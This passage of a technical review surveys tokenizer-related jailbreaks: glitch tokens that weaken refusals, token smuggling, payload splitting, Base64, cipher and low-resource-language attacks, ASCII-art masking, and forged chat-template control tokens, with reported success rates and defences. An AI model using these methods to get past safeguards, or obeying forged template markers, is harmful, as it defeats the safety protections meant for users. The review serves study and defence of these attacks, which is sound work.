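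An incomplete token may be common in training and still be fragile, because the model has seen it next to only a few other tokens. Eugene Jang and colleagues studied this in *Improbable bigrams expose vulnerabilities of incomplete tokens in byte-level tokenizers* (2025). An improbable bigram is a pair of incomplete tokens that together spell valid text but hardly ever occur side by side. The researchers found that such pairs often led models to invent an unrelated string. The same phrases caused far fewer errors when split differently, so the characters themselves were not the main problem. Improbable bigrams are a purer case of dependence on the tokenizer than " SolidGoldMagikarp", because each token in the pair can be well trained.

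A model can also output two incomplete tokens that don't fit together, producing bytes that no program can display. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) argues that a byte-level tokenizer makes this unavoidable. A related problem is that StarCoder2's tokenizer has no token for the byte F1 and inserts the model's end-of-document marker instead.

### Why the counts differ so much

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports far more glitch tokens than any earlier study, an average of 14.88% of the vocabulary across ten models. Land and Bartolo typically found 0.1–1%. They confirmed 556 glitch tokens in Llama 3 8B, while *GlitchPatch* counted 22,026 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size.

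The definition accounts for much of this. Like Li and colleagues, the GlitchPatch researchers labelled a token a glitch if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. But a model has no direct access to a token's letters, so it can miscount them even in a word it interprets and uses correctly. Tang and colleagues also recounted their results under narrower definitions. The averages below are calculated from their counts for each model.

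| What counts as a glitch | Tokens in ten models | Average share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to repeat the token | 146,079 | 8.1% |
| Fails to repeat or spell it | 207,604 | 11.6% |
| Fails to repeat, spell or count it | 265,098 | 14.9% |

Tokens that fail only the counting task make up 15% to 29% of each model's total. Even the strictest count is much higher than Land and Bartolo's, and the scoring may be one reason. GlitchPatch requires a byte-for-byte copy from one prompt. Land and Bartolo use several prompts, partly because models often drop the space at the start of a token. They also set a deliberately strict threshold, which they acknowledge misses some tokens that cause errors. Still, it seems unlikely that a model never learned one in seven of its vocabulary entries.

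The wider count includes tokens that cause errors that matter to users. Tang and colleagues took 2,000 of these tokens for each of five models and embedded them in ordinary tasks, such as answering a question about a named product or completing code. The models failed at least one of three tasks for 70.7% of the tokens. But such tokens are rare in typical use, and only 1.9% of the questions in four standard benchmarks contained one.

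### Do glitch tokens get past refusals?

The open-source tool garak, which scans language models for weaknesses, includes many of the 2023 strings, but the stated goal of its test is only to "make the model fail to repeat a word". Failing to repeat a username isn't a jailbreak. An early sign of worse behavior came when a string of question marks and hyphens led OpenAI models to insult the user.

In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that glitch tokens "readily bypass safety mechanisms" in many models, and they reported the problem to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Their repair, GlitchEdit, lowered the average rate of unsafe output from 96.36% to 2.87%. In a later safety test for *GlitchPatch*, run by a team with the same lead researchers, the rate before any repair was only 23.4%. GlitchEdit lowered it to 8.8% and GlitchPatch to 6.1%.

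The choice of tokens is the most likely reason for the difference. For the GlitchPatch test, the researchers wrote 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models and put a glitch token into each request. They drew the tokens at random from all those that met their wide definition, which included tokens whose letters the model merely miscounts. The 23.4% is an average over strong and weak tokens, whereas an attacker would choose the strong ones or try several. If each try had an independent 23.4% chance of success, twelve tries would have a 96% chance of at least one success. The two results are compatible if the earlier experiments used tokens selected for their effect or allowed repeated attempts. Differences in models, requests and judge could also account for some of the gap. Within the GlitchPatch test alone, the rate before repair ranged from 17.3% on Llama 3.1 70B to 30.9% on Mistral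 7B.

Neither figure shows how much the glitch token adds. Some models answer some harmful requests even without one, and Tang and colleagues don't report how often that happens for the GlitchPatch requests. Their repair partly makes up for this missing control, because GlitchPatch splits the glitch token into other tokens without changing the text of the request. The rate of unsafe answers fell by about three-quarters after the repair, which suggests that the requests themselves didn't cause most of them. The remaining 6.1% also includes requests whose tokens GlitchPatch couldn't repair. If those still drew unsafe answers at the old rate, they would account for more than half of it.

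This is good evidence that the exact token matters, but it doesn't explain why the token weakens refusals. The token's embedding may be unlike anything in safety training, which would push the model outside the range of inputs on which it learned to refuse. A useful test would be to insert an ordinary but equally irrelevant string into the same requests, and then re-split that string.

In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang and colleagues also report that the effect transfers between models with different tokenizers, and to commercial chatbots and moderation systems. This is surprising, because a tokenizer without the entry would split the string into ordinary pieces. Overlapping vocabularies may partly explain it. Qwen, Llama 3 and StableLM 2 all extended or adapted the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and inherited entries such as " ForCanBeConverted". Transfer among such models fits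 the usual account of glitch tokens, but transfer to a model with an unrelated vocabulary would suggest that the string also works for some other reason, perhaps as distracting text.

### Repairs inside and outside the model

Before GlitchPatch, repairs worked inside the model. *GlitchProber* (2024) monitors activity in the model's middle layers and corrects values that look abnormal. GlitchEdit blends the glitch token's embedding row with the rows of normal neighbours. GlitchCleaner trains a small add-on that switches on when a glitch token appears. GlitchPatch changes only the token IDs that enter the model. The table shows Tang and colleagues' comparison of the four. Most figures are averages for ten models, but the unsafe rate covers three.

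| Repair | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Unsafe output | Hours to prepare | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 23.4% | – | – |
| GlitchProber | Activity in middle layers | 24.6% | 21.2% | 2.2 | about 9% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.4% | 8.8% | 4.3 | none |
| GlitchCleaner | Small trained add-on | 70.7% | 15.6% | 10.4 | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | Token numbers in the input | 85.1% | 6.1% | 0.9 | under 0.1% |

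GlitchCleaner fixes more tokens than GlitchEdit but prevents fewer unsafe answers, so the share of tokens fixed is a poor measure of safety. That share also depends on the test. *GlitchProber* reported an average repair rate of about 50%, twice its rate in the later comparison.

Tang and colleagues first tried to replace glitch tokens from outside the model by deleting the merges that create them. On Llama 3.1 8B, this repaired 37% of the glitch tokens but broke almost 10% of the normal ones, leaving the model with more glitch tokens than before. Normal tokens broke because longer words are built from the same pieces. For example, "rastructure" is a glitch token in one Qwen model, but the tokenizer needs it to build "Infrastructure". Without that merge, "Infrastructure" splits into three tokens that the model handles badly.

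GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer alone. It lets the tokenizer finish, then looks up each token in a table of known glitch tokens and swaps in a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same bytes. To choose the sequence, the program shortlists up to eight candidates and tries them in twelve prompts that involve repeating, spelling and counting. The score of a candidate is

*U* = *F*/12 − 2 · *R*/*P* − 0.02 · *A*/8

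where *F* is the number of failed prompts that the new sequence fixes, *R* the number of previously successful prompts that it breaks, *P* the number that succeeded at first, and *A* the number of extra tokens. Suppose the original token succeeds in four prompts, and a three-token replacement fixes seven of the other eight. Its score is 0.58. If it also breaks one of the four, the score drops to 0.08, barely above the minimum of 0.05. The winner must also pass separate prompts that played no part in the scoring.

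GlitchPatch cannot turn a normal token into a glitch token, because normal tokens are never in the table. A company can also remove the table at any time without changing the model. But it has to rebuild the table whenever the model's weights or tokenizer change, and some tokens have no usable replacement. In one Qwen model, 5% of the glitch tokens had none, mainly single bytes and other short pieces. The gains in ordinary tasks were also more modest than one might expect from the 85%, with average accuracy on inputs with glitch tokens rising from 45.2% to 67.8%.

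### Newer models and prevention

Recent models still have glitch tokens. In DeepSeek-VL2, a model for text and images, the GlitchPatch tests found 20,426 glitch tokens among 129,280 vocabulary entries, and 11,126 of those glitch tokens failed the repetition task. GlitchPatch repaired 84.5% of all the glitch tokens found. For GPT-5, Tang and colleagues cite Lennart Finke's *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025). GPT-oss is OpenAI's open-weight model, so anyone can examine its embeddings for signs of which strings it saw in training. The evidence for the newest models is thinner. Tang and colleagues cite a user's report of endless repetition for GPT-6 and a post on the forum LessWrong for Claude Opus 5.

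As the title of Finke's post suggests, rare tokens can expose private information about a model's development even when they pose no safety risk. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) shows that these tokens help an outsider work out whether a particular dataset was used to train the tokenizer. Deleting them weakens this signal, but how the tokenizer then splits the affected strings can still reveal that the dataset was used.

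The most direct remedy is to avoid creating glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo advise developers to build the tokenizer from text that resembles the training data, process both in the same way, and check for under-trained tokens after a small trial run. They also suggest limiting how much a single document can contribute to a merge. *From Where Words Come* (2026) supports this for code models. Variable names and their parts made up 44% of the under-trained tokens in a small StarCoder2 model, and the paper argues that developers could prevent many of them by giving large code repositories less influence. *MUTANT* (2025) filled the last 10% of a vocabulary with common multi-word phrases rather than increasingly rare word fragments. A small model trained with this vocabulary had far fewer glitch tokens than one with a plain BPE vocabulary of similar size. According to *Stop Taking Tokenizers for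 Granted* (2026), however, developers seldom identify glitch tokens.

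## Splitting, encoding and disguising forbidden words, 2023–2024

In early 2023, ChatGPT users found ways around refusals by splitting, encoding or redrawing the words most likely to cause them and leaving the model to work out what the words meant. Unlike glitch-token attacks, these methods didn't require knowing the odd entries in a particular vocabulary.

### Token smuggling

The name "token smuggling" goes back to a Reddit post of February 2023, whose title included the phrase "smuggle illegal tokens to the backend". Prompts of this kind describe a few functions in a programming language and ask the model what the program would return, although no program runs. The sensitive word appears in the code only in pieces. To take a harmless example, the user might store "straw" as *a* and "berry" as *b*, then ask a question about *a* + *b*.

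A version for GPT-4 was circulating within days of the model's release on 14 March 2023. It asked GPT-4 to predict what another language model would write next. Pirate Wires (2023) credited this version to Alex Albert's newsletter, The Prompt Report. Albert also ran Jailbreak Chat, a website where, according to Fortune (2023), visitors could submit prompts and vote on how well they worked.

People used the term "token smuggling" loosely. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), a paper about a prompt-hacking competition, treats it as another name for payload splitting, in which the model has to combine several parts of an input. Schulhoff's *Obfuscation/Token Smuggling* describes it as roughly the same as obfuscation, which also covers typos, synonyms and encoded text. In one variant, the prompt contains only the start of a word and the model has to guess the rest.

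### Payload splitting against OpenAI's filters

Kang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested splitting and obfuscation in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, published that same February. They reasoned that a model that follows instructions well behaves a bit like a computer, so tricks for getting malicious programs past security software might also work on the model. In a harmless demonstration, they defined *b* as "Write a Twitter thread" and *a* as " on inflation", then asked ChatGPT to write down *b* + *a* and answer it. ChatGPT joined the strings and wrote the thread.

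OpenAI filtered prompts, filtered answers, and trained its model to give useless answers to malicious requests. An attack counted as successful only if it triggered none of these defenses. The researchers wrote 25 scenarios, but 13 of them, mostly scams and fake product reviews, got through without any attack, so the results cover only the other 12. Payload splitting worked on 11 of those. Obfuscation, such as writing "CVID" for "COVID-19", and a fictional story told over several prompts each worked on all 12.

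Kang and colleagues wrote each prompt in fewer than ten attempts, so a person could find a working prompt fairly quickly, but these numbers don't measure how often a first try would work. OpenAI blocked many of the prompts after the researchers reported them, but modified versions still worked.

The tokenizer probably contributed little. Most of the cuts in the researchers' examples fell between words, which leaves each word with more or less its usual tokens. The fictional story, which involved no cuts, worked slightly better than splitting. Splitting may also have succeeded partly because a filter looking for a forbidden request can't find one that appears only in parts.

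### Does the model fail to join the pieces?

The popular explanation was that the model joins the pieces only after it has started to answer, when it is too late to refuse. Pirate Wires described token smuggling this way.

Tokenizers routinely split ordinary words, and models still understand most of them. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that models combine the pieces into something like a whole word, mainly in their early to middle layers, before they produce any output. They did this even when researchers split words that are normally a single token. According to *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), information from the earlier pieces first reaches the position of the last piece, and the model then combines it with that piece's embedding.

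But the explanation could still be right in some cases. In *From Tokens to Words*, 23% of multi-token words never became readable as whole words at their last token, and the 2026 study covers only words that normally have a single token. More importantly, the pieces in these experiments were adjacent, while a smuggling prompt puts them in separate variables with code in between, so the model has to follow an instruction to join them. The two studies don't show when the model joins pieces separated this way.

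Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Jigsaw Puzzles*, come closer to a test. They split each of 189 harmful questions across several messages, with instructions to assemble and answer it. One version separated the harmful words from the rest of the question but left them whole, and the other also cut those words in two. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, as judged by Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content.

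| Model | Plain question | Pieces, words left whole | Pieces, harmful words cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.9% | 93.6% | 93.7% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 54.7% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.0% | 84.7% | 86.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0% | 44.5% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.6% | 79.9% | 86.9% |

Most of the effect appeared even without splitting words. Splitting added 12 percentage points on GPT-4o and nothing on GPT-4. The instructions that accompanied the pieces also pushed the model to comply, so splitting explains only part of the increase over the plain question. Even the gain from splitting may not involve the tokenizer, since the harmful word would also no longer appear in one place for a model that processed single letters. On GPT-4o mini, splitting lowered the share of questions that succeeded at least once in five attempts from 98% to 96%, often because the model could not put the pieces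 back together.

Schulhoff's *Payload Splitting* offers another popular explanation, that the model focuses on solving the puzzle and fails to evaluate the request. This is hard to test directly, but like the results above, it points to the unusual task, rather than the tokens, as the reason these attacks work.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The most influential account of why such prompts work is *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two ways safety training can fail.

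Developers train chatbots to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. Competing objectives arise when a prompt sets these aims against each other. For instance, a user can require the answer to begin with an enthusiastic opening. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless, and is then less likely to refuse because refusals hardly ever follow such openings in ordinary text. Zou and colleagues' suffixes exploit the same tendency. In Wei and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 answered 22% of harmful requests when the prompt required an enthusiastic opening, and 6% when the required opening was just "Hello!"

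Mismatched generalisation arises because the main training run covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model can learn a skill from the web that its safety training did not cover, and use it without the usual caution.

Their main example is Base64, a standard way of writing any data in 64 common characters, used for email attachments among other things. It takes three bytes (24 bits) at a time, cuts them into four groups of six bits, and writes one character for each group. The word "hug" becomes "aHVn", but with a space in front it becomes "IGh1Zw==", which shares no characters with the first version. The same word can therefore look different depending on its position, and the tokenizer cuts these forms into pieces that have little to do with the word. Large models learned to read Base64 anyway because it is common online.

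Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, using 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. They read every response themselves and labelled it as a refusal, an answer to the request, or unclear. The table shows the share of requests that each model answered.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Base64 request, ordinary answer | 9% | 0% |
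| Base64 request, Base64 answer | 34% | 38% |
| Sensitive phrases split up | 34% | 59% |
| Request hidden among unrelated ones | 44% | 47% |
| Popular role-play prompt from Jailbreak Chat | 75% | 0% |
| Base64, required opening and rules against refusing | 56% | 66% |
| The same, plus rules about style | 69% | 84% |
| The same, plus website content and a set format | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 methods | 100% | 100% |

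With only 32 requests, each one changes the result by about 3 percentage points, so small differences mean little. The best combinations also worked on a larger set. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 generate 317 further requests that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked plainly. The last combination in the table got answers to 93% of them from GPT-4 and 87% from Claude.

The two Base64 rows are the most informative about the tokenizer. Both attacks encode the request, so its tokens are much the same, but asking for an encoded answer as well raised success from 9% to 34% on GPT-4 and from 0% to 38% on Claude. Wei and colleagues conclude that the start of the model's answer helps determine whether it refuses. Hiding a request among unrelated ones worked better than Base64 on both models, even though it leaves every word of the request intact.

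Because GPT-4 and Claude are closed models, Wei and colleagues could confirm their account only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described their account as a prominent hypothesis and the causes as poorly understood. Mismatched generalisation is also easy to apply after the fact, since one can say of any successful prompt that safety training didn't reach it. But it does predict that an encoding will stop working once developers extend safety training to it.

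### Why more capable models were more exposed

An encoded request succeeds only if the model understands it and then doesn't refuse:

*P*(answer) = *P*(understands) · *P*(does not refuse | understands)

A more capable model raises the first factor, while whether the second falls depends on safety training. Together, Wei and colleagues' labels and a later Base64 test in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) show both effects.

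| Model | Encoding | Unclear | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, early 2023 | Base64 | 91% | 6% | 3% |
| GPT-4, early 2023 | Base64 | 0% | 66% | 34% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Base64 | 0.2% | 99.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4, early 2023 | ROT13 | 62% | 22% | 16% |
| Claude 1.3 | Base64 | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| Claude 1.3 | ROT13 | 91% | 6% | 3% |

Base64 attacks failed on GPT-3.5 only because it couldn't read the encoding. GPT-4 could read it and answered a third of the requests. GPT-4 usually couldn't decode ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "hug" becomes "uht". Of the ROT13 requests that got a clear response, it answered about two in five, a share similar to that for Base64.

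GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a vocabulary, so the tokenizer can't explain the difference between them, or why Base64 had almost stopped working on GPT-4 by June. Yong and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards against it. They used a different and larger set of requests, but that probably doesn't explain a drop from 34% to 0.2%. The drop is roughly what mismatched generalisation predicts, although nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the change was in the model's training or in a filter around it.

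More capable models were not more vulnerable to every attack. One role-play prompt worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 and 97% of requests to GPT-3.5. Claude 1.3 refused all role-play attacks, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to. It even refused a harmless request in the same form.

Wei and colleagues used these results to argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a request written in it, and human reviewers may struggle too. Larger models and more data would not solve the problem on their own, because safety training has to cover every new skill a model gains. The researchers guessed that GPT-5 might follow instructions in ROT13. They also had the models look for encodings themselves. Claude suggested Base64, and GPT-4 suggested Spanish in "leetspeak", which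 replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols.

### Ciphers, real and pretended

In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) held whole conversations in cipher. In the prompt, they told the model that it was a cipher expert, explained the cipher, and gave three harmful questions with harmful answers, written in the cipher. They tried Morse code, a Caesar cipher that moves each letter three places ("hug" becomes "kxj"), and ASCII codes, which replace each letter with a number ("hug" becomes 104 117 103).

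They also tried SelfCipher, which has the same structure but no cipher. They told the model in the prompt that the conversation would be in an unspecified code, but everything after that was in plain English. The table's figures for unsafe answers come from 199 questions about crime, with GPT-4 as the judge. "Readable" means a person found the answer natural and relevant.

| Form of the conversation | Readable, GPT-3.5 | Readable, GPT-4 | Unsafe, GPT-4 | Unsafe, GPT-4, harmless examples |
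|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English with harmful examples | 100% | 100% | 1.0% | – |
| Morse code | 0% | 86% | 55.3% | 39.7% |
| Caesar cipher | 0% | 94% | 73.4% | 25.6% |
| ASCII codes | 48% | 100% | 68.3% | 2.0% |
| SelfCipher | 100% | 96% | 70.9% | 1.0% |

SelfCipher is the best evidence in this group that an attack does not need unusual tokens. Its questions and examples use ordinary English tokens, yet GPT-4 gave unsafe answers about as often as with a real cipher. When Yuan and colleagues changed the name of the code in the instructions to "English", the rate of unsafe answers fell from 70.9% to 1.0%. They suggest that the word "cipher" evokes a hidden code inside the model. A simpler possibility is that the model treated the conversation as a kind of role play and took its role from the harmful examples.

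At least some of the real ciphers seem to weaken GPT-4's refusals even without harmful examples to imitate. When the researchers replaced the harmful examples with harmless ones, unsafe answers almost disappeared for ASCII and SelfCipher, but GPT-4 still gave them to a quarter of the questions in the Caesar cipher and two-fifths of those in Morse code.

The tokenizer, if anything, hinders the attacker here, because a Caesar cipher works on letters, which a model doesn't process directly. GPT-4 could use the cipher, apparently because its training data included such ciphers. It failed to learn a random alphabet that Yuan and colleagues invented, even from more than ten examples. Models that can read a code don't always give harmful answers in it. Claude 2 gave readable answers in ASCII codes 96% of the time, and none was harmful.

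### Languages with little training data

In their main experiment, Yong and colleagues put 520 harmful requests through Google Translate, sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 in 12 languages, and translated the answers back into English. GPT-4 answered fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani.

The usually quoted figure of 79% is the share of requests that were answered in at least one of these four languages. By the same measure, the figure was 22% for four languages with moderate amounts of data (Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai and Hebrew) and 11% for four with plenty (Mandarin, Arabic, Italian and Hindi).

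The amount of safety training in each language seems to explain the attack's success better than the tokenizer does. A tokenizer built mostly from English text cuts other languages into smaller pieces, and GPT-4's probably cuts Bengali and Thai, which have their own scripts, more finely than Zulu or Scots Gaelic, which use the Latin alphabet. Yet the attack succeeded less often in Bengali (13%) and Thai (10%). Yong and colleagues classify their result as a case of mismatched generalisation, but say that they show how the attack works and not why, since OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data.

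Poor understanding limited this attack, as it had limited ROT13. About two-thirds of the answers in Hmong and Guarani were unclear. GPT-4 often just named the language or translated the request into English, and in some cases it mistook a computer script for the script of a play. The harmful answers were also less detailed than those from the role-play prompt, which the researchers attributed to GPT-4 writing better in English.

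### Letters drawn in ASCII art

In *ArtPrompt*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) replaced the sensitive word in a request with ASCII art that spells it in large letters, drawn over several lines with ordinary characters such as asterisks and spaces. A person sees the letters at a glance, but a language model receives the lines as a single sequence, so the parts of a letter that touch on the page may be far apart in the input.

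The models read such letters badly. GPT-4 did best, reading 25% of single letters and digits and 3% of strings of two to four characters. Jiang and colleagues think the attack works because the model can often guess the hidden word from the rest of the sentence. If so, the picture mainly keeps the word out of the prompt, and a blank might work nearly as well.

The researchers tested 50 harmful requests on five models, with and without three defences that Jain and colleagues had studied. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4, as the judge, gave the answer the highest harmfulness score.

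| Request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 1% |
| With ASCII art | 78% | 32% | 52% | 76% | 20% | 52% |
| ASCII art, perplexity filter | 78% | 28% | 50% | 76% | 18% | 50% |
| ASCII art, re-split tokens | 54% | 56% | 30% | 86% | 32% | 52% |
| ASCII art, paraphrased | 70% | 36% | 8% | 52% | 30% | 39% |

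These figures allow the attacker a free choice of lettering style. With the single best style, the average was 36%.

Re-splitting the tokens left the attack's average success rate unchanged, lowering it on two models and raising it on three. If the attack had depended on particular tokens, it should have become less successful on all of them, as the GCG suffixes did on Vicuna and Guanaco. The test isn't quite clean, because this version of re-splitting also added spaces to the text, which altered the pictures. Jiang and colleagues think the added spaces amounted to a new lettering style, which may have helped the attack. The tokenizer and the reading of text as a single sequence do explain why models read the pictures so poorly.

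The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 to read ASCII art, which raised its accuracy from 10% to 72%. The share of answers with the highest harmfulness score then fell from 72% to 64%. The difference is four answers out of 50, so the evidence is weak, but unlike the Base64 results, it suggests that a model that reads a disguise better may also recognise what it should refuse.

### Encodings against models of 2025 and 2026

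Single encodings became much less effective once developers knew about them, and attackers moved on to less familiar encodings and combinations. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Jailbreak* reported that instructions written in hexadecimal, which represents each byte as two characters ("hug" becomes 687567), had got past ChatGPT's safeguards. The finding came through a bug bounty programme for language models that Mozilla had launched in June 2024.

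*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) studies Wei and colleagues' Base64 method alongside newer jailbreaks from bug bounties and a professional testing organisation. Several of the newer ones combine an encoding with a persona, a fictional dialogue or a disguised answer. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesises that techniques a model resists individually may still work together, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training. Wei and colleagues' combinations had already shown this pattern in 2023.

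Language models can now read simple codes with little difficulty. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), five recent models broke between 65% and 86% of the first-tier tasks, which require a working attack on a cipher as its designers specified it and are far harder than decoding Base64. The researchers could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because those models' safeguards blocked the work. Some developers also train separate classifiers on encoded prompts.

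*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) showed that ciphers can still be used to attack Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash through their ordinary chat interfaces, and that classifiers for harmful content did not stop these attacks. Previously, such attacks had been a threat mainly where a company let customers fine-tune its model on their own examples.

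## Special tokens and chat templates as a way in

In July 2023, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini was using GPT-4 to write code. When he asked it about GPT-2's tokenizer, it began writing about obesity partway through its answer. Carlini explained in *Little Bobby endoftext* (2023) that the cause was the special token that marks the end of a document. The token took effect only when GPT-4 wrote it, not when Carlini typed it. He got GPT-4 to write the token by having it remove the spaces from a string.

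Carlini could only guess at the explanation. GPT-4's main training probably used this token to separate unrelated documents, so the text after it has no connection to the text before. The chat version probably ends its replies with a different token, and the software around the model checked only for that one. When GPT-4 produced the older token, the software didn't stop it, and it started a new document on a random subject. Carlini reported the bug to OpenAI, which wasn't worried about anyone exploiting it, and he agreed that it was "not really an exploit".

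His title alludes to a web comic in which a school loses its student records because a pupil's name contains a database command. This is SQL injection, an old attack on databases. It works when a carelessly written program builds a command by pasting in a name that a user has typed. The database receives one string with no reliable marker of where the name ends, so it runs any command inside the name. Chat templates also put control and data in the same channel. The standard fix for databases is to send the command and the data separately. A language model has no second channel, so developers can adopt only part of that fix.

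Template attacks involve three faults that need different repairs. The tokenizer may turn typed text into a real control token. The model may treat ordinary text that merely resembles the template as genuine. Or the template itself may be slightly wrong, with no forgery involved.

### Typed text that becomes a control token

Many tokenizers search a text for the names of special tokens before splitting the rest, and developers of open models publish those names. The same function usually encodes both the chat template and the messages inside it, so a special token typed by a user gets the same number as one written by the operator's software, and the model receives the same input in both cases.

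Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, audited 256 of the most downloaded chat models on a public hub and found that every tokenizer turned typed markers into real control tokens. The usual advice is to switch on an option that splits special tokens like ordinary text, but 56.6% of the tokenizers could still produce a control token with it on. The option covers only tokens that developers have labelled as special, and many developers had not labelled the markers for tool results and the model's reasoning. This problem affected 85% of Qwen tokenizers and 72% of DeepSeek's, but none from Meta, Google or OpenAI. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, found the same gap in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. The gap matters most for agents, because they receive web pages and emails as tool results.

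Attackers can also use real control tokens for jailbreaks. In *MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), typed markers made part of the user's message look like the start of the model's own reply. Two hosting platforms, Poe and HuggingChat, passed such markers through to the models. On Poe, the method succeeded on 94.1% of requests to Llama 3.1 405B, compared with 54.1% for a persuasion-based method. Markers placed inside sensitive words also hid requests from guard models. For example, Llama Guard 3 flagged 80% of the prompts without this trick and 19% with it.

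Zhu and colleagues also measured how much the markers contributed by replacing each one with a random ordinary token. Average success on four open models fell from about 62% to 29%. Llama 3.3 accounted for much of the drop, falling 50 points, while Qwen 2.5 fell only 11.

Deleting typed markers doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues found ordinary tokens whose embeddings lie close to those of the markers. The closest substitutes worked about as well as the markers, but success fell steeply with distance. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1, Zhan and colleagues restored a blocked attack by using the embedding of the nearest ordinary token, but not by using the average embedding of the pieces that spell the marker. Finding a substitute requires the model's weights, so this method works only against open-weight models. There is also no particular reason to expect a substitute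 that works on one model to work on another.

### Crashing the server

Control tokens also affect the software that runs the model. *Token Injection* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the security conference Black Hat Europe, showed that special tokens in a plain text message could crash this software. Some of these tokens stand for an image or a video. When the software finds one, it looks for the image or video that should accompany it, and fails because the user never sent any. One server often handles hundreds of people, so a crash can cut all of them off.

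According to Black Hat's summary of the talk, the attack needed no login. It affected six widely used programs for running models, including vLLM and Ollama, and cloud platforms such as Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure. Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the vLLM project fixed the problem. Four other projects had not responded, the developers of a fifth did not consider it a vulnerability, and Meta classed it as something users could only do to themselves. Ding and colleagues also ran an automated search from outside for ways to read or alter other users' conversations. They found none, but thought the question needed deeper work.

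Of the attacks in this section, these crashes depend most on special tokens. The program fails because it processes a particular token ID, so a lookalike string that the tokenizer splits into ordinary tokens should not crash it.

### Encoding messages without control tokens

The repair is to encode the template and the messages differently. In the version that Yang and colleagues propose, the software writes the template's markers directly as token numbers. It passes everything else through a copy of the tokenizer whose table of special names is empty. If *E*(*t*) is the set of tokens that this copy produces for a text *t*, and *C* is the set of control tokens, then

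*E*(*t*) ∩ *C* = ∅ for every *t*

A typed marker still reaches the model, but as ordinary tokens. The guarantee doesn't depend on anyone listing the strings an attacker might try. Yang and colleagues nevertheless tested 16,415 markers altered in ways such as changing capitals or adding spaces. Without a defence, 27.3% of them produced a control token. The usual option reduced this to 5.1%, and the new method reduced it to zero.

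Filters that delete or disguise markers can also block forgery, but they damage the text, which is a nuisance for anyone who asks a chatbot about chat templates. On 200 tasks that involved copying, counting or editing markers, models scored 2.2% when a filter had deleted the markers, 8.5% with no protection and 59.9% with the new encoding. The score without protection is low partly because a model that copies a real end marker ends its own turn. On prompts without an attack, the new encoding produced exactly the same tokens as the old one.

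Ding and colleagues reported that almost no open models used Hugging Face's built-in protection, and noted that the serving programs wouldn't start with it switched on.

### Text that only looks like the template

Even when encoding stops a user from producing a real marker, the model can still respond to a convincing imitation. Yang and colleagues tested this on five open models from different developers. They hid the same instruction in text that the model was supposed to treat as data, changed only what came before it, and counted a success if the model produced the requested string.

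| What introduces the instruction | Ordinary encoding | Safe encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Forged system text | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |

For a forged user turn, the marker's appearance added about 30 percentage points, while its status as a real control token added only 7. Even a misspelled marker worked. The safe encoding made forged system text more effective, perhaps because it kept the injected instruction inside the user's turn, where instructions normally appear. It largely stopped forged tool results, although almost all of the reduction came from one Qwen model.

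Zhan and colleagues found that real control tokens matter much more. They hid forged system text in a tool result and tested whether an agent would then call the attacker's tool. The characters stayed the same throughout, and only the encoding changed. Splitting a marker also adds tokens, so for comparison they kept the real markers and split some ordinary words until the token counts matched. The gap they report is

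Δ = success(real markers, words split) − success(markers split)

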